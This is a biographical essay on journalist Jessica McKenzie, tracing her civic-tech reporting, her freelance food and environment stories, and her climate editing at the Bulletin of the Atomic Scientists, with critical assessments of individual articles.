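# Jessica McKenzie: from civic-technology journalism to climate editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

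## Reporting on technology and politics at techPresident and Civicist

Jessica McKenzie is an American journalist who writes and edits stories about climate change at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit magazine and website founded in 1945 that covers nuclear risk, climate change, disruptive technologies and biosecurity. Earlier, in the mid-2010s, she reported on technology and politics for the New York news site techPresident and later became managing editor of its successor, Civicist.

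Both sites covered civic technology, or civic tech, meaning digital tools intended to help people take part in public life or help governments serve them. A typical example is Loomio, made by a cooperative with roots in New Zealand. Groups use it to share ideas and raise concerns online as they work towards a course of action that everyone can accept. In openDemocracy's *From Occupy to online democracy*, Loomio's makers described how Wellington City Council had used it to ask the public what the city's planned alcohol strategy should include.

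Personal Democracy Media, the organisation of Andrew Rasiej and Micah Sifry, was behind both sites. It was best known for Personal Democracy Forum, an annual conference that began in 2004 and ran for more than 15 years in New York, Europe and Central America; Personal Democracy Forum's *Speaker Database* lists 1,371 names. Rasiej and Sifry started techPresident in 2007 to follow the internet's effect on the coming presidential campaign. By McKenzie's time it covered much more. In its last months techPresident (2015) ran pieces on Romanian budget data and participatory budgeting in Paris alongside stories about Congress and Hillary Clinton's emails. In January 2015 Rasiej and Sifry opened Civic Hall, a shared workplace in Manhattan for people working in civic tech.

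McKenzie's own dates are harder to establish. Her staff biography, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Jessica McKenzie*, lists an internship at The Nation, a political magazine, without a year. An older biography, The Conversationalist's *Jessica McKenzie* (2019), has no year either. Her earliest traceable techPresident byline is from 28 August 2014 and her last from 1 April 2015, but she may well have started sooner.

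Between 14 January and 1 April 2015, techPresident published sixteen pieces under McKenzie's name, about three every two weeks. Six were about Civic Hall, a venture of her own employer. Four of these were interviews with people whom Civic Hall had invited to work there for a month and give feedback. Another covered the launch party, where the 23 speakers included representatives of three financial supporters, Microsoft, Google and the Omidyar Network. She wrote drily about the open house, where, after several sessions, "a theme emerged. Feelings." But the Civic Hall pieces are a poor guide to her judgement as a reporter.

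### The experiment in Provo

Her story of 26 March 2015, *In Utah, Participatory Democracy Powered by Loomio and NationBuilder*, is more central to the beat. That week a group called The People's Lobby had begun its first experiment in participatory democracy, in which residents help make policy as well as elect policymakers, in Provo, a city of just over 115,000 in north-central Utah. The group combined Loomio with NationBuilder, software that organisations use to find supporters, track their activity and get them to meet in person. Eilis O'Neill had profiled NationBuilder for techPresident two months earlier, when its customers ranged from civic activists to gelato shops.

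In a statement preserved in ParticipateDB's *The People's Lobby*, the Lobby's founders wrote that officials complain about seeing the same six people at every public meeting, while citizens suspect that money and influence count for more than turning up. Age was also a problem in Provo. The median resident was 23.5 years old, according to *Provo People's Lobby* (2015), an article in Brigham Young University's student newspaper, The Daily Universe, and students angry about unsafe jogging trails or predatory towing had no obvious place to complain.

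A second article in The Daily Universe described the procedure. Any resident could post a policy suggestion on the Lobby's website, where others commented on and rated it. Residents could also enter a random draw, and those selected spent a month together online. In the first week they introduced themselves and discussed what they liked about Provo and what needed work. Next they debated which issue to spend the rest of the month on. They then wrote a policy on it, and the City Council voted on whether to take it further. The Lobby never released the participants' names with the policy, so nobody had to answer publicly for a proposal.

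The draw addresses the complaint about the same six people more directly than any other part of the design, but its effect is probably limited. Only residents who had volunteered could be drawn, so it spread the places more fairly among volunteers but did nothing to bring in other residents.

McKenzie wrote within days of the launch, too early for results. Her opening was suitably cautious, presenting greater participation as the aim of the process without claiming that it would work. A Civicist follow-up reported results that summer, and Loomio (2015) recommended it to its users in August. McKenzie was working at Civicist by then or soon would be, and she may have written the follow-up, but neither Loomio nor the other site that quoted it named the author.

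The other site, a blog about democratic reform called Represent, titled its post *Successful participatory democracy experiment is actually quite boring*. Over four weeks, the participants held five discussions and wrote 205 comments. They sent the City Council three priorities for supporting agriculture and public green space. All three were already on the council's agenda in some form, and Jeff Swift, who spoke to Civicist about the project, admitted he was let down at first: "I would have wanted something exciting."

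Represent's blogger was delighted that Provo's residents had asked for things as dull as parks and farms. People who distrust public participation tend to predict that the public would bring back hanging if it could, and the requests are a fair answer to that fear. They are much weaker evidence that the Lobby gave anyone influence, because the council was already working on what it agreed to do. The second group of participants also chose green space, a coincidence that the writer in The Daily Universe thought "quite revelatory" for the council. Perhaps it was, but the article ends by inviting readers to join the Lobby and is closer to promotion than to reporting.

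### Identity, public records and falsehood

In her earliest and most sceptical story from these years, *The Uncertain Future of India's Plan to Biometrically Identify Everyone* (2014), McKenzie examined Aadhaar, the Indian programme that gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. The programme began in 2010, and more than 630 million of India's 1.2 billion people had enrolled by the time she wrote.

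McKenzie argued that Aadhaar was becoming "practically, if not legally, mandatory". India's Supreme Court had ruled in 2013 that the government could not make the Aadhaar card a condition of receiving assistance, yet people needed one to buy cooking gas or open a bank account. Delhi was about to require the number for registering a marriage, and fishermen in Gujarat had heard that they couldn't go to sea without biometric identification. The government had created the programme largely to deliver subsidies efficiently and with less corruption. McKenzie found no evidence that it had reduced corruption, and she reported that the poor, its intended beneficiaries, ran the greatest risk of exclusion.

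McKenzie also covered the politics of Aadhaar. Narendra Modi had attacked the scheme as a candidate, but within months of becoming prime minister he called for faster enrolment. He also planned to bring 75 million more households into the banking system by 2018, and linking Aadhaar numbers to the plan would require settling the legal questions first. A second biometric scheme, the National Population Register, was also collecting fingerprints and iris scans, along with each person's family relationships, nationality, occupation and education. The register was compulsory by law, and the home ministry wanted to distribute subsidies through it instead of Aadhaar. McKenzie expected the experiment to continue in some form.

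The story begins and ends with an 11-year-old boy in Andhra Pradesh who allegedly killed himself after he couldn't get a card because of his webbed fingers. His headmaster had told him he needed the card for school. A local official said webbed fingers were not a legitimate reason for rejection, and an investigation was still to come. Much of the story's emotional force comes from a case whose facts were unsettled at the time, but the marriage registrations and the fishermen are enough to support its argument about compulsion.

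On 13 February 2015, McKenzie wrote about an unusual use of public records. Little League had just stripped Jackie Robinson West, a youth baseball team from Chicago, of its championship title, based on evidence that a private citizen, Chris Janes, had found in public records and taken to the authorities. McKenzie called him a whistleblower and a concerned citizen, then asked: "So why does his triumph make people feel so bad?" The question was awkward for techPresident's readers, many of whom wanted governments to publish far more data. The day before, the site had run an opinion piece by Matt Stempeck in favour of adding data from outside government to official data. Janes had used open records for the kind of scrutiny that transparency advocates recommend, and children had lost their title as a result. In her headline, McKenzie left open whether this was use or "misuse" of the records.

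A month later she covered the launch of Data Justice, a group that wanted to treat the power of data companies as an economic question. Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who writes the blog mathbabe, had announced in *Data Justice Launches!* (2015) that she was joining the lawyer Nathan Newman and Frank Pasquale, a law professor at the University of Maryland, to start it. Newman's first report came out the same day, and the Huffington Post's *Big Data Is an Economic Justice Issue, Not Just a Privacy Problem* summarised it. Newman argued, roughly, that advertisers go where the user data is, and that a few platforms hold most of that data and have the computing power to exploit it. A new competitor has little to offer advertisers and struggles to enter the market. Concentration therefore leads to more concentration, which better privacy rules alone wouldn't undo. McKenzie seems to have accepted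 the premise, since her headline the next day referred to "Society's Big Data Problem" as a given.

She was gentler with start-ups. On 5 March she introduced Quorum, a platform from two Harvard seniors that used public data to work out which members of Congress cared about an issue and which had the power to act on it. She wrote, without qualification, that it automated most of a lobbyist's legwork. Her only comment on Place I Live, a website that turned open data into neighbourhood profiles for homebuyers and renters, was that it assumed people want to avoid pollution, crime and unemployment. The difference from her Aadhaar story is easy to understand, since that story was about a system people had to use to go to school.

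She was more openly impatient with the political system that such tools were supposed to repair. In a 13 March article on new crowdfunding platforms, she described a talk at Civic Hall by Benjamin Yee, a former Democratic fundraiser. Yee asked a full room who had ever given money to a campaign, and nearly every hand went up. When he asked who thought it had made a difference, no one raised a hand. McKenzie commented that money talks only when there is enough of it to buy a phone call or an invitation to a fundraiser, and that everything else "is just chatter".

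McKenzie's last traceable techPresident story, published on April 1, 2015, covered Fiskkit, a new social platform where readers could flag faults in news articles. Fiskkit had recently won a social impact award at a start-up festival. McKenzie used the phrase "fake news" more than a year before the 2016 US election made it common, and she meant the hoaxes that The Washington Post was then rounding up every Friday. She considered biased wording, sweeping or unsupported claims and false assertions in ordinary journalism more insidious, and these were the faults Fiskkit let readers mark. Her headline was *With Fiskkit, Anyone Can Criticize the Media*. That openness is part of the idea's appeal, but it also means that readers can flag true sentences as easily as false ones.

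### Managing editor of Civicist

On 1 May 2015, Personal Democracy Media announced Civicist and said that it would mothball techPresident. The new site would follow campaigns but focus mainly on people who use technology for social good. Joshua Benton's *techPresident is being rebooted as Civicist* (2015), published by Nieman Lab, a site about the news business, treated Civicist as techPresident under a new name. Rasiej and Sifry remained in charge. They had also recruited outside writers from the field. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Meet Civicist* welcomed several of them by name, including Hollie Russon Gilman and Marci Harris.

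McKenzie was Civicist's managing editor, though neither of her biographies dates the post. She had left by 23 April 2019, when The Conversationalist, an online magazine, described her as a freelance journalist in Brooklyn and a former managing editor of Civicist. She probably left somewhat earlier. She had been writing for The Conversationalist since mid-February of that year, and in 2018 she completed the Lede Program, a data journalism course at Columbia University, which would fit with a change of job but doesn't prove one.

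Civicist closed soon afterward, in 2020, according to its entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic-technology projects. A second entry there gives the reason only as "Pivoted". The site is no longer online, so her years as an editor are much harder to trace than her months as a reporter.

She kept writing about technology for a while after she left. Of the twenty-five articles she wrote for The Conversationalist between February and August 2019, one was about the far right's manipulation of social media platforms, another was titled *The People v Big Tech*, and a third offered advice on how to "beat the algorithms" and become better informed. Three more were about climate change and the environment. As a freelancer, she was turning to food and the natural world. By the time Hakai Magazine described her as an independent journalist, her credits included The New Food Economy,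 CityLab and The New York Times.

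## Freelance reporting on food, nature and the environment

The Lede Program, which McKenzie completed in 2018, teaches journalists to write code and use it to gather and analyse data. She made little obvious use of that training in her longer stories from the next few years, which she built from farm visits, interviews and published figures. The closest she came to data journalism in them was a chart of manure digesters based on a federal database.

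Most of these stories appeared in The Counter, a news site originally called The New Food Economy. *Policy, not recipes* (Bilton, 2017) described it as a publication for underreported stories about the food system. McKenzie was probably writing for it by February 2018, when the site uploaded the Civic Hall headshot on her author page. The site lists seventeen of her stories, the last from 26 August 2021. The later ones include reports on a lawsuit accusing Safeway of overcharging for toilet paper (June 2020) and on the refrigerants that supermarkets would have to phase out because they damage the climate (May 2021).

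Her work for other outlets is harder to date. Her biographies list The New York Times, National Geographic, Backpacker and CityLab without giving article titles or years. Her biography in Hakai Magazine, which covered coastal life, lists CityLab and The New York Times but not Audubon. Her first traceable Audubon byline is from April 2020, so the CityLab and Times pieces are probably older than that. Grist now features a story she wrote for the Bulletin, but she already listed Grist among her credits as a freelancer, so at least one earlier piece of hers must have run there.

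### Technology in the supermarket

In The Counter's *Why blockchain won't fix food safety—yet*, apparently from early 2018, McKenzie examined software that Walmart and IBM had been developing since 2016 to track food from farm to shop. Walmart hoped to find the source of contaminated food quickly by using a blockchain, a digital ledger in which cryptography ties each entry to the one before it, making the record very hard to alter. In late 2017, an E. coli outbreak had sickened more than 60 people in the United States and Canada and killed two, and the American authorities could identify the likely cause only as "leafy greens".

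Walmart's best evidence for the new software came from a test with sliced mangoes. Frank Yiannas, the company's vice president of food safety, had asked his team to trace one package back to its source, which took them six days, 18 hours and 26 minutes. Walmart then recorded its mangoes in the software for 30 days, with 16 farms and the packers, brokers and warehouses along the route taking part, and the same search took 2.2 seconds.

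McKenzie saw a weakness in how information about food enters the blockchain. A bitcoin exists only as an entry in a ledger, but somebody has to report what happened to a mango, and a blockchain stores mistakes and lies as permanently as facts. In the pilot, people mostly uploaded images of their existing safety certificates. IBM's Brigid McDermott conceded that the data would at first be no cleaner than before, though she and Yiannas expected people to behave better once others could see their records. Mitchell Weinberg, the founder of a firm that detects food fraud, disagreed because people who adulterate food are skilled at hiding what they do, and McKenzie largely sided with him.

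She was right about fraud but should have questioned the 2.2-second figure more. Yiannas himself attributed the speed to having everything recorded digitally, and an ordinary shared database might have been just as fast. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Walmart Has a New Way to Track E. Coli Contaminated Foods* that by September 2018 Walmart was asking its suppliers of lettuce and other leafy greens to use the system. Weinberg had worried that the scheme needed everyone to take part. A buyer of Walmart's size can do a lot to get suppliers to join, but it can't make them honest in the same way.

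*Stop & Shop now has big, goofy-looking robots patrolling its aisles*, McKenzie's June 2019 story in The Counter, is about a supermarket robot called Marty. Stop & Shop, a chain in the north-eastern United States, had introduced more than 200 of them since January. The robots had large googly eyes, reportedly cost $35,000 each and rolled through the aisles looking for spills. When a robot found one, it called staff over the loudspeaker to clean it up. One employee, Kristen, called Marty "a glorified Roomba" that didn't even vacuum. Employees told McKenzie that it also called them for grape stems and twist-ties, and once for a customer's cart.

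McKenzie wanted to know what the company was getting for its money. The subject was touchy because more than 30,000 Stop & Shop workers had gone on strike that spring. Jennifer Brogan, the company's director of external communications, told her that Marty was not meant to replace anyone and that there were no plans to give it more to do. Kristen's managers, however, had told Kristen that they eventually wanted it to check shelves for missing stock and wrong prices. McKenzie reported both accounts and wrote that, if the managers were right, the question was why the company was misleading the press and its customers.

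The managers were right about how the robot would be used. In September 2023 Stop & Shop announced that Marty would monitor stock and prices at more than 300 stores, according to Retail Customer Experience (2023). The announcement vindicates McKenzie's decision to take a shop worker's word as seriously as a spokeswoman's, though it doesn't prove that Brogan misled anyone, since plans can change in four years.

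She overstated the evidence on jobs. She wrote that Stop & Shop's Dutch parent company, Ahold Delhaize, had "explicitly" told shareholders it was investing in automation to supplement or even replace human labour. In the passages she quoted from its annual report, the company treated union demands as a business risk and presented robotics partly as a way to "manage labor shortages", which suggests but does not state that robots will replace people.

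When McKenzie asked about surveillance, Brogan said that the company stored Marty's pictures for "a very short period" and then destroyed them. Brogan didn't specify the period, and McKenzie could not establish who had access. One customer, who had met the robot without warning, thought it was there partly to catch thieves. Brogan denied this and said the eyes were only there to make Marty look friendly. They may have worked on some people, since The Day's column *Stop & Shop Robo-Cop* (2023) describes being "downright giddy" at every sighting.

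### Farms and public money

In November 2018, McKenzie went home to Emporia, Kansas, to report on soybeans. They had grown in the field beside her house when she was a child, but she had never asked where they went. That year, China's imports of American soybeans fell by 94 percent during a trade war with the Trump administration. For The Counter's *The explosive dominance of soy over a century went unnoticed* (2018), she rode in the combine harvester of John Hertlein, who farmed about 580 acres with his son. She disclosed that her parents owned six of those acres and that the income was a tiny fraction of what they lived on.

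Most of Emporia's farmers sell to a local plant run by Bunge, the country's largest soybean processor. Bunge declined to comment, so McKenzie described how the industry generally works. A processor cracks and steams the beans, rolls them into flakes and draws out the oil with the solvent hexane. The oil goes into food or industrial products, and the flakes become animal feed. Farmers have no say in which of these products their beans become.

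Hertlein's finances looked bad. In earlier years farmers had tried to sell at $10 a bushel or more. Now local prices were well below $8, and the federal relief payment of 82 cents a bushel covered less than half the difference. McKenzie calculated that even if the government doubled the payment, farmers might only break even.

She also looked for a farmer who had found another way to sell. Darin Williams grew non-GMO soybeans, including a tofu variety that he shipped to a guaranteed buyer in Taiwan. He was still earning less than before, because the futures market set his price too. The Department of Agriculture expected American farmers to plant 6.6 million fewer acres of soybeans in 2019, but neither man planned to cut back much. Corn cost more to plant in that part of Kansas and brought in less. Two farms in one corner of one state are too few to represent the other 300,000 soybean growers,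 but they help show why a sensible farmer would keep planting a crop that had just lost its biggest customer.

McKenzie's most ambitious food story is *The misbegotten promise of anaerobic digesters*, published by The Counter in December 2019. A digester is a heated, airless tank in which bacteria break down manure and release biogas, mainly methane and carbon dioxide, which farms burn to make electricity. New York State had spent $26 million on 22 digesters, nearly $1.2 million each, and had announced another $16 million. McKenzie concluded that the environmental benefits didn't justify the public expense.

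Her case rests on a contrast between two farms. Wagner Farms, near Albany, had 400 cows and a digester that powered the farm, although the payoff had been smaller than the family hoped. When McKenzie visited, the digester was making more gas than the generator could handle, and the farm was burning off the surplus, which nobody measured. Thirty miles away, Breese Hollow Dairy kept 60 Jersey cows on pasture, where manure gives off almost no methane. Manure produces the gas only where there is no oxygen, as in the pits and lagoons where large farms store it. McKenzie therefore saw digesters as a remedy for a problem that large farms had created. She particularly criticized a $20 million federal funding round under the Obama administration, open only to farms with the equivalent of about 700 dairy cows or more.

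Curt Gooch of Cornell University, whose programme advised the digester industry under a state contract, told McKenzie that the economics would "basically never work" on a 500-cow dairy in New York, so it made sense to fund the biggest farms. Wagner's disappointing returns tend to support his view.

A digester greatly reduces warming compared with an open manure lagoon. McKenzie used the figure that methane has 25 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, and burning a tonne of methane produces only about 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so she was unfair to put the word "reduction" in quotation marks. The reduction disappears when a digester is compared with pasture, and she rightly noted that the usual estimates of a digester's benefits leave this comparison out. But she compared only the emissions from manure. Cows also belch methane, on grass as well as in barns, and grass-fed cows tend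 to give less milk, so a country that moved its dairies to pasture would have to keep more cows or produce less milk. McKenzie noted that American milk production often exceeded demand, which answers part of this objection.

Her evidence on water is stronger. The nitrogen and phosphorus in manure pass through a digester and can still pollute rivers and groundwater. Dane County, Wisconsin, put $3.3 million into a digester to protect its lakes. Three spills there released 435,000 gallons of liquid manure within five months, and an explosion later blew off a cover. She had less evidence that subsidies were encouraging companies to build more factory farms, relying on a report about Smithfield Foods by Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns against digesters.

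The dispute has continued. Wainer, Love and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing the Livestock Manure Digester and Biogas Controversy*, checked both sides' claims and found that digesters can reduce some of the harm from industrial animal farming, including smells and methane. The Microbiologist's *Manure digesters on farms carry limited benefits and potential harms* is more pessimistic, reporting only a limited cut in greenhouse gases, and hazards that may outweigh the benefits. These findings make McKenzie's doubts about the subsidy look reasonable, though she gave digesters too little credit for the methane they capture.

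McKenzie's biography at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits her with "awards or honorable mentions" from the North American Agricultural Journalists, the Newswomen's Club of New York and the "Society for Advanced Business Editing and Writing". The last is a slip for the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing, which a Syracuse University notice names correctly. The biography gives no titles or years, so it doesn't show which stories were honoured or which honours were awards rather than honourable mentions. The digester story seems an obvious candidate for the agricultural journalists' honour, which evidently came in a year other than 2020. Agri Marketing's *North American Agricultural Journalists Names Its 2020 Writing Contest Winners* (2020) doesn't include McKenzie, and it lists The Counter only for a feature by Jessica Fu.

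### Birds and the outdoors

McKenzie also writes Pinch of Dirt, a newsletter about hiking, gardening and the natural world. Around 2021, a columnist recommended it and five other newsletters in Outside's *The Best Outdoorsy Email Newsletters*, mentioning her tips on urban hiking in New York and her discomfort with misanthropic coverage of crowded parks.

Her first traceable piece for Audubon magazine, from 20 April 2020, was about habitat restoration projects that had put off controlled burns and the removal of invasive species because of the pandemic. Since then she has written mainly about art for the magazine. Of the nineteen Audubon pieces listed under her name up to March 2026, seventeen are about artists and their work. Sixteen of these cover pictures or sculptures of birds, and one covers plants grown from seeds that birds had eaten before they hit windows and died.

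She wrote most of these after joining the Bulletin, three or four a year. Several involve climate change. In September 2022 she wrote about George Boorujy's painting of a western tanager in a climate-devastated future, and that December about Mayuko Fujino's flock of American robins, a common species that warming threatens. Others have little to do with her work at the Bulletin. Her Audubon subjects in 2025 included an ivory-billed woodpecker piñata and a portrait of a wood stork, and in March 2026 she wrote about two great green macaws made of cut paper.

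## Climate reporting and editing at the Bulletin

McKenzie joined the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 18 October 2021, after at least two and a half years of freelancing. *McKenzie joins the Bulletin as associate editor* (Ahmed, 2021) announced that she would oversee the Bulletin's climate coverage.

Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the Bulletin in Chicago, and its interest in climate came much later. Kim (2020), in *Panic Time*, described it as eager to establish itself in the field when Jerry Brown became its executive chair, shortly before he stepped down as governor of California. In *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, an entry in the charity directory The Good Beginning, the Bulletin says that people created nuclear weapons, climate change and disruptive technologies and can therefore control them. That doesn't quite follow, since carbon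 dioxide stays in the air long after emissions stop, but it does explain why one magazine covers all three. The editors divide the work by subject. McKenzie's has been climate throughout, while Sara Goudarzi was disruptive technologies editor, a post that covers AI, in the December 2025 issue.

McKenzie's title has changed at least once. Drollette (2022) called her an associate editor when introducing the July 2022 issue, and a contributor's note to her work gave the same title in 2024. The Bulletin's newsletter of 29 December 2025 listed her as climate editor (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), and by September 2026 her staff biography gave only "an editor". The Bulletin doesn't seem to have announced a promotion. The later titles may describe much the same job, since she had been responsible for climate coverage from the start.

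### Bitcoin and stranded gas

McKenzie had written about bitcoin's energy use before she joined the Bulletin. Her story for Grist, which Mother Jones republished as *How Bitcoin Mining Keeps Old Fossil-Fuel Plants Alive*, explained why the currency needs so much electricity. Computers on the bitcoin network verify transactions by solving cryptographic problems, and their owners, called miners, earn new bitcoin for the work. As the price rises, more miners join and the network uses more power.

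In the spring of 2022 she followed this with an investigation for the Bulletin, *This gas would have stayed in the ground if it wasn't for bitcoin*. It examined Big Dog Energy, a company in Pennsylvania that was opening "stranded" gas wells, which have no pipeline to carry the gas to customers. Such gas is usually worth almost nothing, but a company can burn it in generators on the well pad to power computers that mine bitcoin. *Methane would have stayed in the ground* (2022), a daily news digest item from the Center for Western Priorities, reports that McKenzie found Big Dog had installed 30 gas-fired generators at one pad without the state's authorisation.

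State inspectors had found the same thing. Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection had sent Big Dog a notice of violation in January, according to a story by the public broadcaster WPSU that the Allegheny Front carried. Matt Anderson, the company's owner, told WPSU by email that mining had begun at one site in October 2021 and expanded to three. By the time the story ran, the company had paused mining and the federal Environmental Protection Agency had asked it for information.

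McKenzie's headline is a claim about what would have happened without bitcoin, and it is more convincing for these wells than for some others. Where a driller is already flaring gas it can't sell, a miner who burns that gas in a generator adds little carbon dioxide. At a stranded well, however, mining is the reason to produce the gas. "Stayed in the ground" is a little too certain, since somebody might eventually have built a pipeline if gas prices had risen far enough, but it seems right as a description of the company's incentives at the time.

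Her article for the July 2022 magazine, *How bitcoin makes burning fossil fuels more profitable than ever*, was about investors who bought defunct coal plants and restarted them to mine bitcoin, which affected the health and utility bills of people living nearby. The headline was badly timed because bitcoin had just lost nearly half its value in less than six months, as Drollette noted in the same issue.

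One reader objected online that the crypto industry was now driving the use of renewable energy. That spring, researchers at the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had found no contracts for wind or solar power in the filings of a dozen publicly traded crypto companies. This is decent evidence against the reader's claim, but it doesn't cover the whole industry, and the reader had also mentioned hydropower.

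A later case in Pennsylvania exposed another problem, which is that a company can open a stranded well to mine bitcoin and then stop mining long before anyone plugs the well. In December 2022, Diversified Energy restarted wells in Horton township that another company had drilled in 2011 and left idle. It applied for a permit for generators to power mining equipment, but didn't wait for an answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the mine had since shut down without notifying regulators. Pennsylvania already has an estimated 350,000 orphaned and abandoned wells, and the state can end up paying to plug them.

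Mother Jones republished the Grist story through Climate Desk, a partnership of news outlets that share their climate reporting. Mother Jones lists seven of McKenzie's stories in all, including one on methane, one on salmon farming in a warming world and one on a casino that invested in geothermal energy. McKenzie also interviews people for the Bulletin. The Bulletin files one interview under the name of the climate activist Bill McKibben, who is presumably the interviewee. In another, published in 2024, the researchers Charlotte Kukowski and Emma Garnett argued that global inequality hinders the behaviour changes needed to cut emissions.

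### Research on cooling the planet

On 20 June 2024, McKenzie (2024) reported on the University of Chicago's new Climate Systems Engineering initiative. The university had hired David Keith to run the initiative and had committed to at least ten new faculty posts. Keith is one of the best-known advocates of research into solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away, for instance with fine particles released high in the atmosphere. In an extract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *The University of Chicago's new climate initiative*, McKenzie wrote that the once-fringe idea was still controversial but gaining ground. She thought the university wanted to become the place where people study such interventions seriously.

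Keith had come from Harvard, where he helped plan a small outdoor experiment. A balloon would have released calcium carbonate particles into the stratosphere and flown back through the cloud to measure how they spread and interacted with sunlight. Harvard cancelled it after years of delay and controversy. Such measurements matter because most of the evidence for solar geoengineering comes from computer models. The journalist James Temple has pointed out that the models don't fully account for practical difficulties, including that no existing aircraft can carry the necessary loads high enough and that the particles might clump together and fall out of the sky.

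Critics mainly worry that solar geoengineering would weaken political efforts to cut carbon. Environmental Health News' *UChicago's climate initiative explores controversial solar geoengineering*, a summary of McKenzie's story, lists this fear along with the risk of unpredictable effects on the climate. It also quotes Michael Greenstone, who directs the university's energy policy institute and expects that people will one day wish they had either large-scale carbon removal or the knowledge to adjust temperatures. Keith made a similar case in a UChicago News podcast, arguing that because emissions are still on their present course, scientists should at least study the option. He said he had expected a lot of criticism at Chicago but had heard very little.

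Greenstone and Keith give a good reason to do the research, but they don't remove the political worry that governments would use the results as an excuse to keep burning coal. A balloon experiment that measures whether particles clump can't test whether that would happen.

McKenzie was also writing about a neighbour, as the Bulletin's office is on the university's campus, at 1307 East 60th Street. The Bulletin has since published a more sceptical view of solar geoengineering. In February 2026, its newsletter *Deny, delay, downplay* featured an essay on problems that the technology leaves unsolved, such as countries using it to wage war on one another.

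### Fire around Athens

In June 2025 McKenzie spent a little over a week in Athens to find out why the hills around the city keep burning. The Bulletin published her account, *A perfect firestorm*, on 18 August. On her way to meet a crew of volunteer firefighters, she saw smoke behind a ridge. Someone was burning tyres, probably for scrap metal, although Greece bans all outdoor fires in that season.

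People cause more than 90 per cent of Greek wildfires, according to Elias Tziritis, who coordinates work on forest fires for WWF Greece. "It's a social problem," he told McKenzie. Giorgos Dertilis, who heads the volunteers in the suburb of Ekali, took her to a wooded park where the shrubs reached almost to the treetops. Sheep and goats might once have kept them down, but grazing has declined across the Greek mountains. A fire can pass through a forest and scorch only the trunks if there is a gap between the undergrowth and the canopy, but without that gap the flames climb the shrubs into the crowns.

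Houses have spread into the woods too, including illegal ones that the government later legalises. When a fire killed 104 people in the seaside town of Mati in 2018, unlicensed buildings and walls cut residents off from the sea. Days before McKenzie arrived, a court convicted nine former fire officials over the disaster, but the prosecutors hadn't raised the illegal construction.

Theodore Giannaros, a fire meteorologist at the National Observatory of Athens, explained to McKenzie how climate change can make fires more dangerous at night. By day, warm ground heats the air above it, and the rising air makes the lowest layer of the atmosphere deep and turbulent. After sunset, that layer normally becomes shallow and calm, the air grows more humid, and vegetation recovers some moisture, which slows a fire. But nights are warming faster than days. If hot air keeps rising after dark, the turbulence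 persists, and a fire can draw down faster winds from higher up and behave in ways firefighters don't expect. Giannaros said that projections of future fire danger probably underestimate the danger because they use only surface weather.

One of McKenzie's figures is confusing. She wrote that Greek wildfires have become less frequent but larger since 2000, "burning nearly 1,500 acres more on average with each passing year". If that applied to each fire, the average fire would have grown by more than 35,000 acres since 2000. She probably meant the total area burned each year.

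The story's policy argument is about what Giannaros called the fire paradox, in which the more fires a country puts out, the more fuel it leaves for the next one. In 2021 WWF Greece found that 84 per cent of the available money for managing wildfires went to firefighting and 16 per cent to prevention. Tziritis said the split was now closer to 70–30 and that he wanted 40–60, without any cut to firefighting. McKenzie doesn't give the figure, but this would require spending on prevention to rise to three and a half times its present level.

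Money isn't the only obstacle. The government has a €400 million programme, AntiNero, that clears undergrowth from high-risk forests. In August 2024, police arrested one of its crews after public complaints and held them for several hours until a prosecutor confirmed that they had permission. Maria Zacharia, a Greek member of the European Parliament, has questioned whether the programme prevents fires and what it does to wildlife. The law also doesn't allow farmers to graze livestock in Parnitha National Park, on the edge of the city, where wolves have returned and the red deer that ate the vegetation have declined. Tziritis blamed an "old mentality" in the forest service. McKenzie quoted nobody from the service in reply, which is the main gap in her reporting.

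McKenzie was more careful about blame in general. Some Athenians had told The New York Times in 2023 that politicians used climate change as an excuse. The prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, had said that the fires showed the reality of climate change. McKenzie sympathised with him "as a climate journalist", but she insisted that climate change was only one cause. Giannaros had warned her that in the worst weather no amount of clearing will stop an extreme fire, which limits what Tziritis's 60 per cent could buy. The money would still help, because most fires don't start in the worst weather, and a forest with less undergrowth is more likely to survive those fires.

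The most effective passage describes her hike through Parnitha. She climbed for hours among pines blackened by the 2021 fire, where there were wildflowers and insects but hardly any shade. When she reached living forest, she understood what the fire had destroyed. The park's Aleppo pines release their seeds when they burn and can grow back on their own unless another fire comes too soon, but its Greek firs usually can't recover without replanting.

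The Pulitzer Center, which funds reporting projects, labels McKenzie a grantee on its 1619 education site, but her biography at the center doesn't include a project. Her Athens reporting would be an obvious candidate, though *A perfect firestorm* doesn't mention a grant.

### Politics and science in 2025

McKenzie wrote about a brief exchange on climate change at a Senate hearing on 25 March 2025, in a story republished by Mother Jones as *Senator Grills Tulsi Gabbard on Omission of Climate From Annual Threat Assessment*. The intelligence agencies' yearly report on threats to the United States had left out climate change for the first time in 11 years. Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, asked Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, whether climate change had been solved. Most of the other questions at the hearing were about a group chat in which senior American officials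 had discussed a coming attack on Yemen, apparently after adding a journalist by mistake.

Gabbard answered that the agencies were aware of the environment but had focused on the most direct and critical threats. King asked several times whether she had told the authors to leave climate out. She eventually said, "I don't recall giving that instruction." Her office didn't respond to McKenzie's request for comment.

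The comparison with earlier years is the strongest part of the story. McKenzie, who had also written about a "harrowing" intelligence report on climate and national security, found nine mentions of climate in the 2024 assessment and a whole section on it in the 2019 one. The 2019 report matters more because Donald Trump was president then too, so a change of party can't explain the omission. Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025) also noted that Dan Coats, Trump's first-term intelligence director, had included climate in his reports.

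McKenzie went further and wrote that ignoring the threats left the intelligence agencies less aware of them and less able to respond. Rod Schoonover, a former official at the National Intelligence Council, told her much the same. They may be right, but the topic's absence from a public report doesn't prove it, since analysts can keep studying a subject that their director chooses to leave out.

In April, McKenzie questioned whether some journalists had gone too far in covering Colossal, a biotechnology company that had announced the birth of pups it called dire wolves, a species long extinct. Mother Jones published the Climate Desk version of her story as *Is the Once-Extinct Dire Wolf Really Back* (2025). In it, she called the announcement a "carefully calibrated" science story that had broken through the news about deportations, layoffs and tariffs.

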